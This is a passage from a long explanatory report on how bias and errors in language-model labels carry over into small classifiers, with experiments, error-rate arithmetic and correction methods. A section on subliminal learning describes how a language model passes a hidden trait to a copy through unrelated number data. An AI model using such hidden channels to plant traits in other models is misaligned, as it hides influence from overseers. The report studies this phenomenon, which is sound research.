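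Hall and colleagues found a milder version of this when they varied the size of their image networks. The smallest networks enlarged the gap substantially, medium-sized ones enlarged it least, and beyond a certain size the effect grew again. The researchers suspect that small networks rely on whatever is easiest to recognise, here the inverted colours, and that large ones have enough capacity to use both the content of the picture and the colours. When the group was easier to recognise than the class, the networks relied on the group most heavily early in training.

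Builders can reduce the effect by adjusting the model's size and settings, but the fairest settings may not be the most accurate. Hall and colleagues tested different strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. The strength that enlarged the gap least was nearly three times the strength that gave the highest accuracy.

Limited capacity can hurt a minority even when every label is correct. Suppose 80% of the majority's posts containing a certain word are abusive, compared with 10% of the minority's, and the majority writes 95% of all posts containing it. Then 76.5% of those posts are abusive, and a model that sees only the word will flag all of them, including the 90% of minority posts that use it harmlessly. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that standard training can settle on a model that mostly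 reflects the majority and neglects features specific to the minority, and that getting past this stage takes a minimum amount of further training.

### Equal results on unequal labels

A builder who suspects group bias may compare the small model's results by group, using the labelling model's labels as the answer key. Suppose the small model flags 90% of the posts labelled "yes" and 10% of those labelled "no" in both groups, so it appears to treat them equally. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give a formula for the gap that this comparison misses. With the labelling model's false positive rates of 5% and 15%, the true gap between the small model's false positive rates is

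(0.90 − 0.10) × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.08

The small model wrongly flags 14% of group A's harmless posts and 22% of group B's. The first factor in the formula grows as the model copies the labels more faithfully, and a perfect copy would have the full gap of 10 points. The formula assumes that the small model's decisions depend on the truth only through the label. This is false for a model that has averaged out some of the labelling errors, so the formula can misstate its gap.

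In another of their examples, which does not need this assumption, one group has perfect labels and a quarter of the other group's labels are wrong. A classifier catches exactly half of the labelled positives in each group, but it catches half of the true positives in the first group and two thirds in the second.

Forcing a classifier's results to look equal across groups can make it less accurate when one group's labels contain errors. Wang, Liu and Levy took a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes, changed 30% of the women's labels at random and required the classifier to identify the same share of labelled positives in both sexes. Measured against the original labels, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels they had not changed.

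## What training experiments show about inheritance

The most direct way to find out how labels affect a small model is to train it twice on the same cases, once with a language model's labels and once with human labels, and then score both versions on new cases that people have judged. Several teams have done this to measure accuracy. Far fewer have measured gaps between groups of people, and most of those used a different kind of labelling model or small model.

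### How much accuracy the small model loses

In early experiments on 14 tasks from published social-science studies, Pangakis and Wolken found that classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels performed about as well as those trained on human labels. The datasets were stored in password-protected archives, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have been trained on the correct labels.

A much larger experiment from October 2026 found a small loss that more data did not remove. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 6,000 radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. The hospital's software highlights alarming words such as "fracture" or "tumor", but should ignore them in phrases like "no evidence of fracture". The small model had to find the words that a report rules out.

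Three language models (GPT-5.3 Chat, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus) each labelled the training reports after seeing ten solved examples. The researchers then trained three kinds of compact text encoder on 42 to 4,200 reports, with labels from either humans or one of the language models. They scored the resulting 1,260 encoders on 1,200 other reports by F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 1.

With up to 840 training reports, encoders trained on language-model labels scored 0.042 lower on average than those trained on human labels. With 1,260 or more, the difference was 0.022. On the full training set, encoders trained on human labels scored 0.977 to 0.985, and those trained on language-model labels scored 0.924 to 0.972.

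Weng and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from systematic errors in the labels, as the theory predicts. But the person who labelled the training reports also wrote most of the answer key, so the encoders trained on human labels may have gained a little by learning that person's habits. This advantage is probably small, since a second doctor independently labelled 1,000 reports and agreed closely, but it could still matter because the gap is also small.

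Labeling the reports with GPT-5.3 cost about $76 and took 6 to 12 hours of work on the prompt, whereas an expert would have needed 63 to 126 hours to label them.

A small model can also beat the models that labelled its training data. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) had three open language models vote on whether news sentences contained loaded wording, which produced a dataset of about 48,000 sentences. They trained a compact encoder on about 34,000 of them. The scores below are Matthews correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

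| Model | Score on the main test set |
|---|---|
| Best single labelling model | 0.614 |
| Majority vote of the three labelling models | 0.639 |
| Encoder trained on 34,000 of their labels | 0.662 |
| Encoder trained on 3,000 human labels | 0.678 |

The encoder probably improved on its labels because training averaged out some of their random errors. It needed about eleven times as many labels to come close to the version trained on human labels. With only 3,000 labels, its score fell to 0.638. On a second dataset, which neither version had trained on, the version trained on language-model labels scored higher (0.205 against 0.174), but both scores are poor.

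### Whether a better labelling model helps

When Weng and colleagues had the language models judge the test reports directly, GPT-5.3 scored 0.974, Gemma 0.957 and Qwen 0.950. Yet the encoders trained on GPT-5.3's labels were not significantly better than those trained on the other models' labels. The researchers suggest that all three language models were so accurate that the differences between them had little effect on the encoders.

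A better labelling model may still help. With 1,260 or more reports, encoders trained on GPT-5.3's labels scored 0.013 higher on average than those trained on Qwen's, with a plausible range of −0.002 to 0.028. The upper end of that range is larger than the average gap between language-model labels and human ones.

The choice of labelling model can matter a great deal when the models are weaker, and the larger one is not always better. Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa, an encoder closely related to BERT, on labels from two versions of Qwen2.5, a model family Alibaba released in 2024. On a task of sorting products into categories, the classifier was 66% accurate when trained on labels from the 3-billion-parameter version and 93% accurate with labels from the 7-billion-parameter version. On hateful and offensive tweets, the smaller model's labels gave the higher accuracy, 87% compared with 84%.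 A builder choosing between two labelling models should therefore train a small model on a sample of labels from each and compare the results.

### Rare categories and unstable verdicts

Average accuracy hides the largest losses. Lu and Smith trained each classifier five times and reported three measures. One, macro-F1, averages F1 across categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Each cell below gives the result with human labels, then with labels from the 7-billion-parameter model.

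| Task | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Texts with the same verdict in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews | 93.8% → 93.0% | 93.8 → 92.9 | 90% → 87% |
| Product categories | 96.3% → 92.7% | 96.2 → 92.9 | 95% → 69% |
| Political stance in party manifestos | 83.6% → 71.5% | 79.4 → 60.6 | 82% → 30% |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 91.1% → 83.9% | 75.2 → 56.5 | 89% → 77% |

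On the tweets, accuracy fell by 7 points and macro-F1 by 19. Lu and Smith read through the mistakes and found that both the labelling model and the classifier did worst on rare categories. This matters in triage, where the most urgent level is usually one of the rarest.

The last column shows the share of texts that got the same verdict from all five classifiers, which differed only in the random elements of training. On the manifestos, that share was only 30%. If a lender's model were that unstable, many applicants' results would depend on which training run the lender happened to keep.

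These figures come from small, fairly old labelling models and at most 5,000 training texts, so they are probably close to a worst case. Weng and colleagues found that overall F1 varied little with 1,260 or more training reports. But many individual verdicts can change while the overall score stays the same, so their result does not rule out the same problem.

Lu and Smith also tried replacing some of the 7-billion-parameter model's labels with human ones. Replacing the labels the model was least certain about raised macro-F1 on the manifestos only from 60.6 to 62.5. When they instead ran the labelling prompt several times with different solved examples and used a human label wherever the answer changed, macro-F1 rose to 78.0, close to the 79.4 with human labels throughout. On the tweets, this method restored most of the lost macro-F1 but did not make individual verdicts any more stable.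 It also raises the cost of labelling, because the model has to label every text several times.

### Errors that the labelling model did not make

Radiologists often rule out a finding in shorthand, such as "(–) Metastasis". In Weng and colleagues' experiment, a BERT encoder trained on human labels recognised 96.8% of the ruled-out words written this way. The same encoder trained on GPT-5.3's labels recognised only 66.1%, even though GPT-5.3 itself recognised 97.2%.

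The labelling model's weakness therefore can't explain the drop. Weng and colleagues list other possible causes, including noise in the labels, information lost in hard labels and chance variation in training. The other two encoders lost much less with the same labels (95.1% to 93.7%, and 96.8% to 91.9%). The test set contained 169 such words and each figure is an average of three runs, so one bad run could account for much of BERT's drop. An organisation that tested only GPT-5.3 would have missed the drop.

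The researchers also compared one pair of ALBERT encoders, the type that lost least from the switch to GPT-5.3's labels. The encoder trained on GPT-5.3's labels misclassified 29 words that the encoder trained on human labels got right. GPT-5.3 made the same mistake on 13 of those words, although the encoder had never seen GPT-5.3's answers for those reports. This overlap is consistent with inheritance.

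GPT-5.3 was right about the other 16, so the encoder introduced those errors itself. In 11 of the 16, it treated a word as ruled out when it was not. In a working hospital, this mistake would suppress an alert about a possible finding, which is usually worse than raising an unnecessary alert.

Horych and colleagues found another weakness when they edited sentences in ways that should not affect the verdict. Replacing one minority with another, for example "Buddha" with "Christ", changed 14.8% of the verdicts from the encoder trained on language-model labels and 10.5% of those from the one trained on human labels. The difference was smaller when they changed place names (2.9% against 1.6%) or replaced names with pronouns (4.3% against 2.9%).

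The encoder trained on language-model labels was also better at reacting to changes that should alter its verdict. When the researchers inserted loaded words such as "shockingly" into neutral sentences, it gave the right verdict 66% of the time, compared with 41% for the encoder trained on human labels. It seems to have been more sensitive to every kind of change in wording.

The minority swap is close to a paired-profile test of a small model trained on language-model labels. It does not show whether one minority fared worse than another. Horych and colleagues did not run the swap on the three labelling models, so the small model's sensitivity to it may have come from the labels or developed during training.

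### Bias that small models learned from human labels

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) also found the dialect bias that Sap and colleagues found in 2019. It describes classifiers trained on five collections of tweets with human labels. Every classifier put tweets in African American English into categories such as hate speech or harassment significantly more often than tweets in standard American English. In most cases the difference was smaller among tweets that contained the same keywords, but it did not disappear, so differences in vocabulary explain only part of it.

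*Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze, 2022) found that human raters had disproportionately labelled tweets in African American English, and tweets in a masculine style, as hateful or offensive. BERT-based classifiers reproduced the pattern. Balancing the training data between groups made the classifiers fairer by gender but not by race, so a builder can't assume that balancing the data will cancel out biased labels.

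### Closer tests with language models

*Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracing a language model's bias into a small model. The researchers compared six language models with trained human raters on 1,698 texts about homelessness from social media, news and council meetings. One of the 16 labels marked opposition to having shelters or housing nearby.

All six models labelled texts as opposed more often than the raters did, by 4.0 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 27.4 points for a small Qwen model. The models seem to have taken questions and any mention of housing as signs of opposition. Of the 117 texts that at least three models wrongly labelled as opposed, 33% contained a question mark, compared with 10% of the texts that were correctly left unlabelled.

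Karr and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to label about 48,000 more texts and trained compact encoders on such labels. They report that this training can reduce the excess of "opposed" labels, but that the encoders inherit GPT-4.1's error patterns on other labels. A builder who checked only the "opposed" label might wrongly conclude that training had fixed the problem.

A narrower excess is also weaker evidence than it seems, because missed cases and false alarms can cancel out, as they did in Zephyr's hate-speech labels. This bias concerns what a text says about homeless people, and the experiment does not test whether the encoders treat writers from different groups differently.

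In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a gap between men and women. They had a language model write deliberately gender-biased biographies and mixed these with real ones, with the biased ones making up 5% to 50% of the training data. They then trained the model to name a person's profession from a biography.

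The model became more accurate on men's biographies and less accurate on women's, whatever the type and amount of biased text. When the researchers had the model recommend salaries, its recommendations rose more for men than for women, widening the gap between them.

This experiment is limited evidence about small classifiers for two reasons. The trained model was a language model with 8 billion parameters, so it may already have had the associations that the new data strengthened. It was also trained on whole biographies written to be biased, which give a model far more to learn from than a yes-or-no label on a real case.

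### How the type of small model changes a gap

*Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of small models, using health records. Its labelling models were neural networks designed for tables, not language models. These networks first learn from many other tables, then make predictions for a new one after seeing some of its labelled rows. The researchers trained boosted trees and small neural networks to reproduce the labelling models' probabilities, and also gave some weight to the true labels.

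They measured two gaps between groups of patients on eight datasets: the difference in how often the model predicts the condition and the difference in error rates. The table shows the results for one of the labelling models, TabPFN v2.6, and for ordinary boosted trees trained only on the true labels.

| Model | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling model | 0.145 | 0.144 |
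| Boosted trees trained on its outputs | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| Small neural network trained on its outputs | 0.108 | 0.162 |
| Boosted trees trained only on true labels | 0.145 | 0.167 |

On average across all the labelling models, boosted trees narrowed the gap in predictions by 0.013 and the gap in error rates by 0.014. The small neural networks narrowed the gap in predictions by 0.034 but widened the gap in error rates by 0.041. There were exceptions, such as one labelling model with which boosted trees widened the gap in error rates by 0.015.

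Tanna and colleagues think that the boosted trees benefited from being simpler than the labelling models and from learning probabilities instead of hard labels. The neural networks' smaller gap in predictions between groups may result from their weaker performance. Their AUCs were around 0.78, compared with about 0.86 for the boosted trees, and on some small datasets their predictions were occasionally almost random. A model that predicts at random gives every group about the same share of positive predictions, regardless of who is ill.

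These averages are a weak basis for choosing a small model in another field. Several of the datasets have only a few hundred patients, so the gaps are uncertain. The true labels may also have corrected some of the labelling models' bias, and an organisation that has only a language model's labels would not get that correction.

A simple inequality limits how far a small model's gap can move from its labelling model's. *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives a proof for models that work on networks of connected records, but the argument applies to any pair of models:

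G_small ≤ G_label + d_A + d_B

G_small and G_label are the gaps between groups A and B in the average predictions of the small model and the labelling model. The terms d_A and d_B are the differences between the two models' average predictions within each group. If the labelling model flags 22% of group A and 30% of group B, its gap is 8 points. If the small model's rates are within 1 point of those rates in both groups, its gap is at most 10 points.

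The same reasoning in reverse shows that the gap must be at least 6 points. So a small model that closely matches the labelling model's rates in each group also keeps most of the gap. The inequality does not apply to error rates, which moved in the opposite direction in Tanna and colleagues' neural networks.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a small classifier on a language model's biased lending, triage or dialect judgments and measured how much of the bias remained. For example, nobody seems to have trained a credit model without race as an input on GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage recommendations and checked how much of the 8.5-point approval gap remained.

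For dialect, the first half of such an experiment already exists. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, pairs of short texts with the same content in standard American English and African American English. The models answered yes or no to questions about each text:

| Question about the text or its writer | Average change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models that changed in this direction |
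|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

Names had much smaller effects than dialect, and on hiring they worked in the opposite direction. All 19 models called people with typically Black names hireable more often than people with typically white names, by 3 points on average. A team that tested its labelling model only with names could therefore miss a large penalty for dialect.

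Törnberg used only 35 pairs of texts and created the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so real posts might produce different gaps. Dialect is still the most promising place to start, because the gaps were consistent across models from nine organisations. But Törnberg did not train a small model, so it is unknown how much of these gaps one would reproduce.

The second half would be fairly simple. A team could collect posts in African American English and have speakers of the dialect rewrite them in standard English without changing the meaning. A language model would label both versions. The team would then train two copies of a small model on the original posts, one using the labels for the originals and the other using the labels for the rewrites.

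If the first copy then flagged new dialect posts more often than the second, the labelling model's response to dialect would be the likely cause. Repeating the test with logistic regression, boosted trees and a compact encoder would show which passes on the most bias. The labelling should not cost much, since Weng and colleagues paid about $76 to label 4,200 radiology reports.

### Subliminal learning

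A careful reader of the labels could find traces of the biases described so far. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a language model picks up a trait from another model through data that seems unrelated to that trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a language model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers, then train a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy says "cat" more often than it did before training.

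One proposed explanation is that the instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the first model produces, and that the tendency to produce those numbers is linked to the tendency to say "cat". Because the copy has the same internal connections, training it to produce the numbers would strengthen both tendencies.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights, a common shortcut known as LoRA, but not when they trained all of a model's weights. It was strongest when the added set was moderate in size.

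The prompt also mattered. In one test, a model trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, and in 13% when there were none. These results come from open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models through the company's training service, whose workings OpenAI does not disclose.

The two models also seem to need a common origin. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, studied only pairs that started from the same version of the same model and left transfer between different models to future work. They also found that the trait can change during transfer. A model instructed to love emerald could increase its copy's preference for green more than for emerald.

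A logistic regression that sees only task labels meets none of these conditions. It shares no internal connections with the labelling model, because each of its weights belongs to a single feature. It also has only one output, so it cannot express an unrelated preference. If a labelling model's preference for cats led it to approve more adverts that mention them, the logistic regression could learn to do the same, but that would be an ordinary systematic error that a check of the labels could find. The same applies to boosted trees. Neither Nief and colleagues nor Zhao and Zhong tested such classifiers, so this conclusion is an inference from how they work.

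The argument is slightly weaker for a compact text encoder, because the encoder starts with weights from earlier training on text. But those weights normally come from a model other than the labelling model, and a single yes or no per case leaves much less room for a hidden signal than long lists of numbers do. The risk is hardest to rule out when a builder trains a copy of the labelling model on that model's written explanations as well as its verdicts.

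## Checking and correcting the labels with human judgments

Builders can use a human-labelled sample to measure how often the labelling model is wrong and to correct its errors, but some corrections fix only an overall rate and leave every individual decision unchanged.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from the cases that the labelling model labelled for training, and each group should have its own sample size. If a group writes 5% of a platform's posts, a simple random sample of 1,000 posts contains only about 50 from that group.

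An overall accuracy figure is not enough, because a program can score well overall and still perform poorly on one group. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024), by Samantha Santomartino and colleagues, tested four programs that label chest X-ray reports, including ChatGPT-4. According to AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*, the programs' overall accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 94.3%, but they performed poorly on patients over 80.

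A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Draw cases at random within each group, and record each case's chance of selection.
2. Have two qualified people label every case from the written rule, without seeing the labelling model's verdict or each other's.
3. Have an expert settle the disagreements and also review a random share of the agreements.
4. Split the sample at random and set one part aside.
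5. Use the other part to compute false positive and false negative rates for each group, and to correct the labels.
6. Once the small model and its threshold are final, test them on the part set aside.

The expert needs to review some of the cases on which the two people agree, because both can make the same mistake. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) shows how to use a sample labelled by two people when the expert reviews only part of it. The method predicts the expert's answer from the two people's labels and other information, then corrects the predictions using the cases the expert reviewed. It requires every case in the sample to have a known, non-zero chance of being sent to the expert. In the paper's experiments, the typical error of the estimates was 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone, provided the other labels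 carried useful information.

For graded labels, such as urgency levels from 1 to 5, Xu and colleagues recommend counting errors of one level separately from larger ones. If the labelling model rates a level 2 patient as level 3, the case may be borderline, but if it rates the same patient as level 5, it probably misinterpreted the case.

### How many cases to check

For an error rate r measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin is

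margin = 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

With 200 true negatives and a false positive rate of 15%, the margin is about 5 percentage points either way. For the gap between two groups, the two terms add up inside the square root:

margin of gap = 1.96 × √(r_A(1 − r_A) / n_A + r_B(1 − r_B) / n_B)

If the rates are 5% and 15%, as in the earlier two-group example, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. That range excludes zero, which is enough to establish that the labelling model treats the groups differently, but it is too wide to show precisely how much.

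| True negatives checked in each group | Margin on a 15% false positive rate | Margin on a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 points | 11.6 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 800 | 2.5 points | 2.9 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. If 20% of a group's posts break the rule, reviewers have to judge about 250 posts to find 200 that don't. Only the other 50 can be used to estimate how often violations are missed, and a false negative rate of 10% measured on 50 cases has a margin of about 8 points.

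When violations are rare, a random sample contains hardly any. The organisation can then check a larger share of the cases that the labelling model flagged and weight each result by the number of cases it represents. Suppose the model flags 3,000 of 100,000 posts, and people judge 300 flagged posts and 300 others. They find 180 violations among the flagged posts, which implies 1,800 in all. They find 3 among the others, each representing about 323 posts, so the model missed an estimated 970 violations, a false negative rate of about 35%.

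That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on three posts. The plausible range is about 10% to 60%. Narrowing that range requires checking many more of the posts that the model did not flag, which is tedious because nearly all of them are harmless.

### How rare conditions distort a machine-labelled test

Testing the small model on the labelling model's labels avoids checking so many cases by hand, but for rare conditions the results can be badly wrong even when those labels are mostly right. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with simulated patients.

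Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease. The labelling model finds all 1,000 but also labels 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as diseased, so it labels 1,900 patients as diseased in total. A small model that makes no mistakes flags only the 1,000 who are ill. Measured against the labels, it seems to catch only 53% of the diseased patients (1,000 of 1,900).

The table extends this calculation to other rates. It shows the share of cases that a perfect small model would appear to catch.

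| Labelling model's false positive rate | Disease in 10% of patients | Disease in 1% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 9% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |

The abstract of Chavoshi and colleagues' paper pairs the 53% with a false positive rate of 5%, but their results section and the arithmetic both give 10%. When a condition is very common, labelling errors instead make the small model look worse at recognising healthy patients. If 90% of patients are ill and the labelling model misses a tenth of them, a perfect small model scored against that model's labels appears to recognise only 53% of the healthy patients.

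Chavoshi and colleagues assumed that the two models' mistakes were unrelated. But a small model trained on the labelling model's answers will share some of that model's mistakes, so a builder who used this test would choose a perfect copy of the labelling model over a model that made no mistakes.

Label errors also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 5% of another, and the labelling model has a false positive rate of 5% in both. Scored against these labels, a perfect small model would appear to catch 69% of cases in the first group and 51% in the second. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, warns that label errors related to patients' demographics can also hide a real bias, because a model may look accurate when it reproduces past underdiagnosis.

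### Reviewers who see the machine's verdict first

Reviewers work faster when they see the labelling model's answer and only have to accept or reject it, but seeing the answer can influence their judgment. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of cases, and seeing its answers leads reviewers to accept a third of those mistakes. The measured error rate is then 6.7% instead of 10%. The mistakes they accept are likely to be the plausible ones, which are also the most likely to recur.

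*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested this influence on doctors, who made a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was biased, the doctors' second attempts often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a plausible odds ratio anywhere from 6 to nearly 6,000. Also, a doctor who kept the same answer was not necessarily influenced by the model.

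The systematic review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* criticizes one study for using human-corrected ChatGPT output as its answer key, calling this "reference-standard contamination".

Showing reviewers the machine's verdict is easier to defend when they are producing extra training labels, because speed matters more for that work. When they label the test sample, they should not see the verdict. An organisation that has already collected test labels from reviewers who saw it can have new reviewers judge a random part of the sample without it and compare the two error rates.

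### A small classifier for police records

A project on California police misconduct files put many of these steps into practice. Andrews (2026) describes it in *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely*, on the website of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The researchers wanted to find the notices that tell officers they are under investigation. These notices give the date of the investigation and the original allegations, but they are scattered through about 2.8 million scanned pages and follow no common template.

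Because a random draw would have produced very few notices, the team scored pages by phrases such as "this is to inform you" and took more of the high-scoring pages. They also limited the number of pages from each county so that a few heavily documented police departments would not dominate the sample.

GPT-4o-mini read the text of each selected page and gave a first verdict, answering no whenever anything was unclear. People checked some of these verdicts and judged about 88% correct, 7% wrong and 5% ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed pages using the text and an image of the page. The image showed details such as whether a memo was addressed to an officer or copied to them.

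Claude agreed with the human reviewers 91.5% of the time on about 460 pages where both gave a clear answer. When they disagreed on borderline pages, such as orders to surrender equipment, Claude leaned towards calling the page a notice by a factor of about three. The team recorded this as a known bias and did not correct it.

The combined labels covered 1,648 pages, of which 291 were notices. Where a person had reviewed a page, their label replaced the machine's. The small model is a logistic regression that fits in a one-megabyte file. Its inputs are weighted counts of words and word pairs, plus five features such as whether "you" appears near "subject" or near "witness", because notices to witnesses look almost the same as notices to subjects.

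For the final test, the team retrained the model on the 1,186 pages labelled only by machines, then scored it on the 462 pages people had reviewed. Its *recall*, the share of notices it found, was 0.927, and its *precision*, the share of flagged pages that were notices, was 0.727. These figures imply that it found 101 of 109 notices and wrongly flagged 38 of the other 353 pages.

Both scores may be too high. The review screen showed GPT-4o-mini's verdict, confidence and reason above the text of the page, and the reviewer pressed a key to accept or reject the verdict. Claude also reviewed GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. If the human reviewers and Claude accepted the same kind of mistake, it entered both the training labels and the answer key, and the small model was marked correct for reproducing it. The 91.5% agreement may be inflated for the same reason.

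The 462 pages were not a fully independent test either. The team had included them in the *cross-validation* it used to choose the type of model, repeatedly training on four fifths of the pages and testing on the remaining fifth. It also used them to pick thresholds for different uses. For example, the model found 95% of the notices at a threshold of 0.42, and raising the threshold to 0.63 increased precision to 0.88.

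Andrews notes that the results do not describe the whole archive, because the team did not choose the test pages at random. Notices made up 24% of the test pages but are rare in the archive, so precision there could be very different. The model gives 91.4% of the archive's pages a score below 0.1. Andrews suggests that a system could reject these pages automatically, since no test page that scored below 0.1 was a notice.

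At most 315 test pages can have scored that low. Even if these were a random sample and contained no notices, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or some 24,000 missed notices among 2.6 million pages. The real number is probably much smaller, because the team deliberately chose test pages that resembled notices. A random sample of low-scoring pages would give a better estimate.

Despite these weaknesses, the human-reviewed pages revealed a problem that did not show up with the machine labels. When the team combined the logistic regression with a random forest, the combination scored higher in cross-validation, where most of the labels came from Claude, but not on the 462 human-reviewed pages. Andrews concludes that the combination had learned Claude's quirks.

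### Corrections to individual labels and scores

Methods for correcting labels differ in what they change:

| Method | What it corrects | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| People override the machine's labels | The labels they check | The same mistakes in unchecked cases |
| Builders drop uncertain labels | The mix of training cases | Confident mistakes |
| Several prompts or models vote | Individual labels | Mistakes that most of them share |
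| Noise-corrected training | The small model's scores | Differences in error rates within a group |
| Prediction-powered inference | An estimated rate or other statistic | Every individual label |
| Design-based supervised learning | An estimated rate or other statistic | Usually, every individual decision |

Overriding labels one at a time changes little in a large training set, since people who check 1,000 of 100,000 labels can change at most 1% of the total. They can correct more by looking for a pattern in the mistakes. If reviewers at the classified-ads site notice that the labelling model flags adverts for harmless vitamins, the staff can correct the prompt and relabel every advert that mentions vitamins. They then need new human-labelled cases to check whether the correction worked.

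The choice of which labels to check also matters. Lu and Smith got much better results by replacing labels that changed between prompts than by replacing the ones the model was least certain about. On product categories, replacing the labels that changed between prompts raised the share of items with the same verdict in all five training runs from 69% to 96%. On hateful and offensive tweets, replacing the least certain labels lowered that share from 77% to 56%.

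Lu and Smith also suggest, but did not test, training a simple model on a small human-labelled sample to predict where the labelling model will be wrong. People could then check those cases first.

Dropping uncertain labels needs no human work but can change how much of the training data comes from each group. If the labelling model is unsure about 5% of one group's posts and 20% of another's, dropping them removes four times as large a share of the second group's posts. The small model then trains on fewer of that group's difficult posts, though it will still have to classify similar ones.

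Voting works well when the models' mistakes are independent. If three models are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Language models often agree with one another more than people do, as Sachdeva and Boudol found for hate speech, so voting will usually reduce errors by less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

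Noise-corrected training uses the measured error rates to recover the true probability p from the probability q that the small model learned:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

As before, a and b are the labelling model's false positive and false negative rates. A builder can apply the formula to the small model's scores or build an equivalent correction into training. In the two-group example, a score of 0.45 becomes 0.47 for group A and 0.40 for group B. This corrects individual decisions, but the builder has to know which group each case belongs to.

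The accuracy of the corrected score depends on how well the error rates are estimated. Group B's false positive rate of 15% is estimated from 200 true negatives, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 10% or as high as 20%, and the corrected score could be between 0.36 and 0.44.

The correction can also make scores less accurate when errors cluster in certain kinds of posts. Suppose group B often uses the harmless phrase from the earlier example, which has a score of 0.80. Applying group B's average error rates raises that score to 0.87, although the correct value is 0. The builder needs error rates for posts containing that phrase, and a small sample will rarely include enough of them.

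### Corrections to an estimated rate

Sometimes an organisation needs a rate more than it needs individual verdicts. For example, a platform may want to know what share of group B's posts break its rule. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the labelling model's verdicts on all the posts with people's verdicts on a random sample:

corrected share = share of "yes" labels + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

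Suppose the labelling model marks 30% of group B's posts "yes". In the sample, people mark posts "yes" 10 percentage points less often than the model does. The correction lowers the estimated share to 20% but doesn't change any post's label.

The gain in precision is larger when the machine labels are more accurate. With the error rates in this example and 1,000 human-labelled posts, the margin of error is about 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for the human labels alone. If the labelling model were wrong on only 2% of posts, the margin would fall to about 0.9 points.

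Egami and colleagues proposed *design-based supervised learning* in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). It gives each case a corrected value:

ỹ = g + (r / π) × (y − g)

Here y is the human label, and g is a prediction of it based on the machine label and other information about the case. The value of r is 1 if a person judged the case and 0 if not, and π is the case's known chance of being selected for human review. The method needs no assumption about how the labelling model's errors arise.

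The corrected values make sense only as an average, so none of them can be used as a verdict on one applicant. Suppose g is 0.3 and a person reviews one case in 100. An unreviewed case keeps the value 0.3, while a reviewed case gets 70.3 if the person said yes and −29.7 if the person said no. The reviewed values are so extreme because they also correct for errors in the many cases that nobody reviewed.

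Both methods can also estimate the weights of a logistic regression, which social scientists use to see how an outcome varies with age or income. A small model may itself be a logistic regression, so a builder could in principle use the corrected weights to make decisions. This is more plausible for a scorecard with five inputs than for a text classifier with thousands of word counts. The experiments described here measured the accuracy of the methods' estimates and did not test whether corrected weights produce better decisions.

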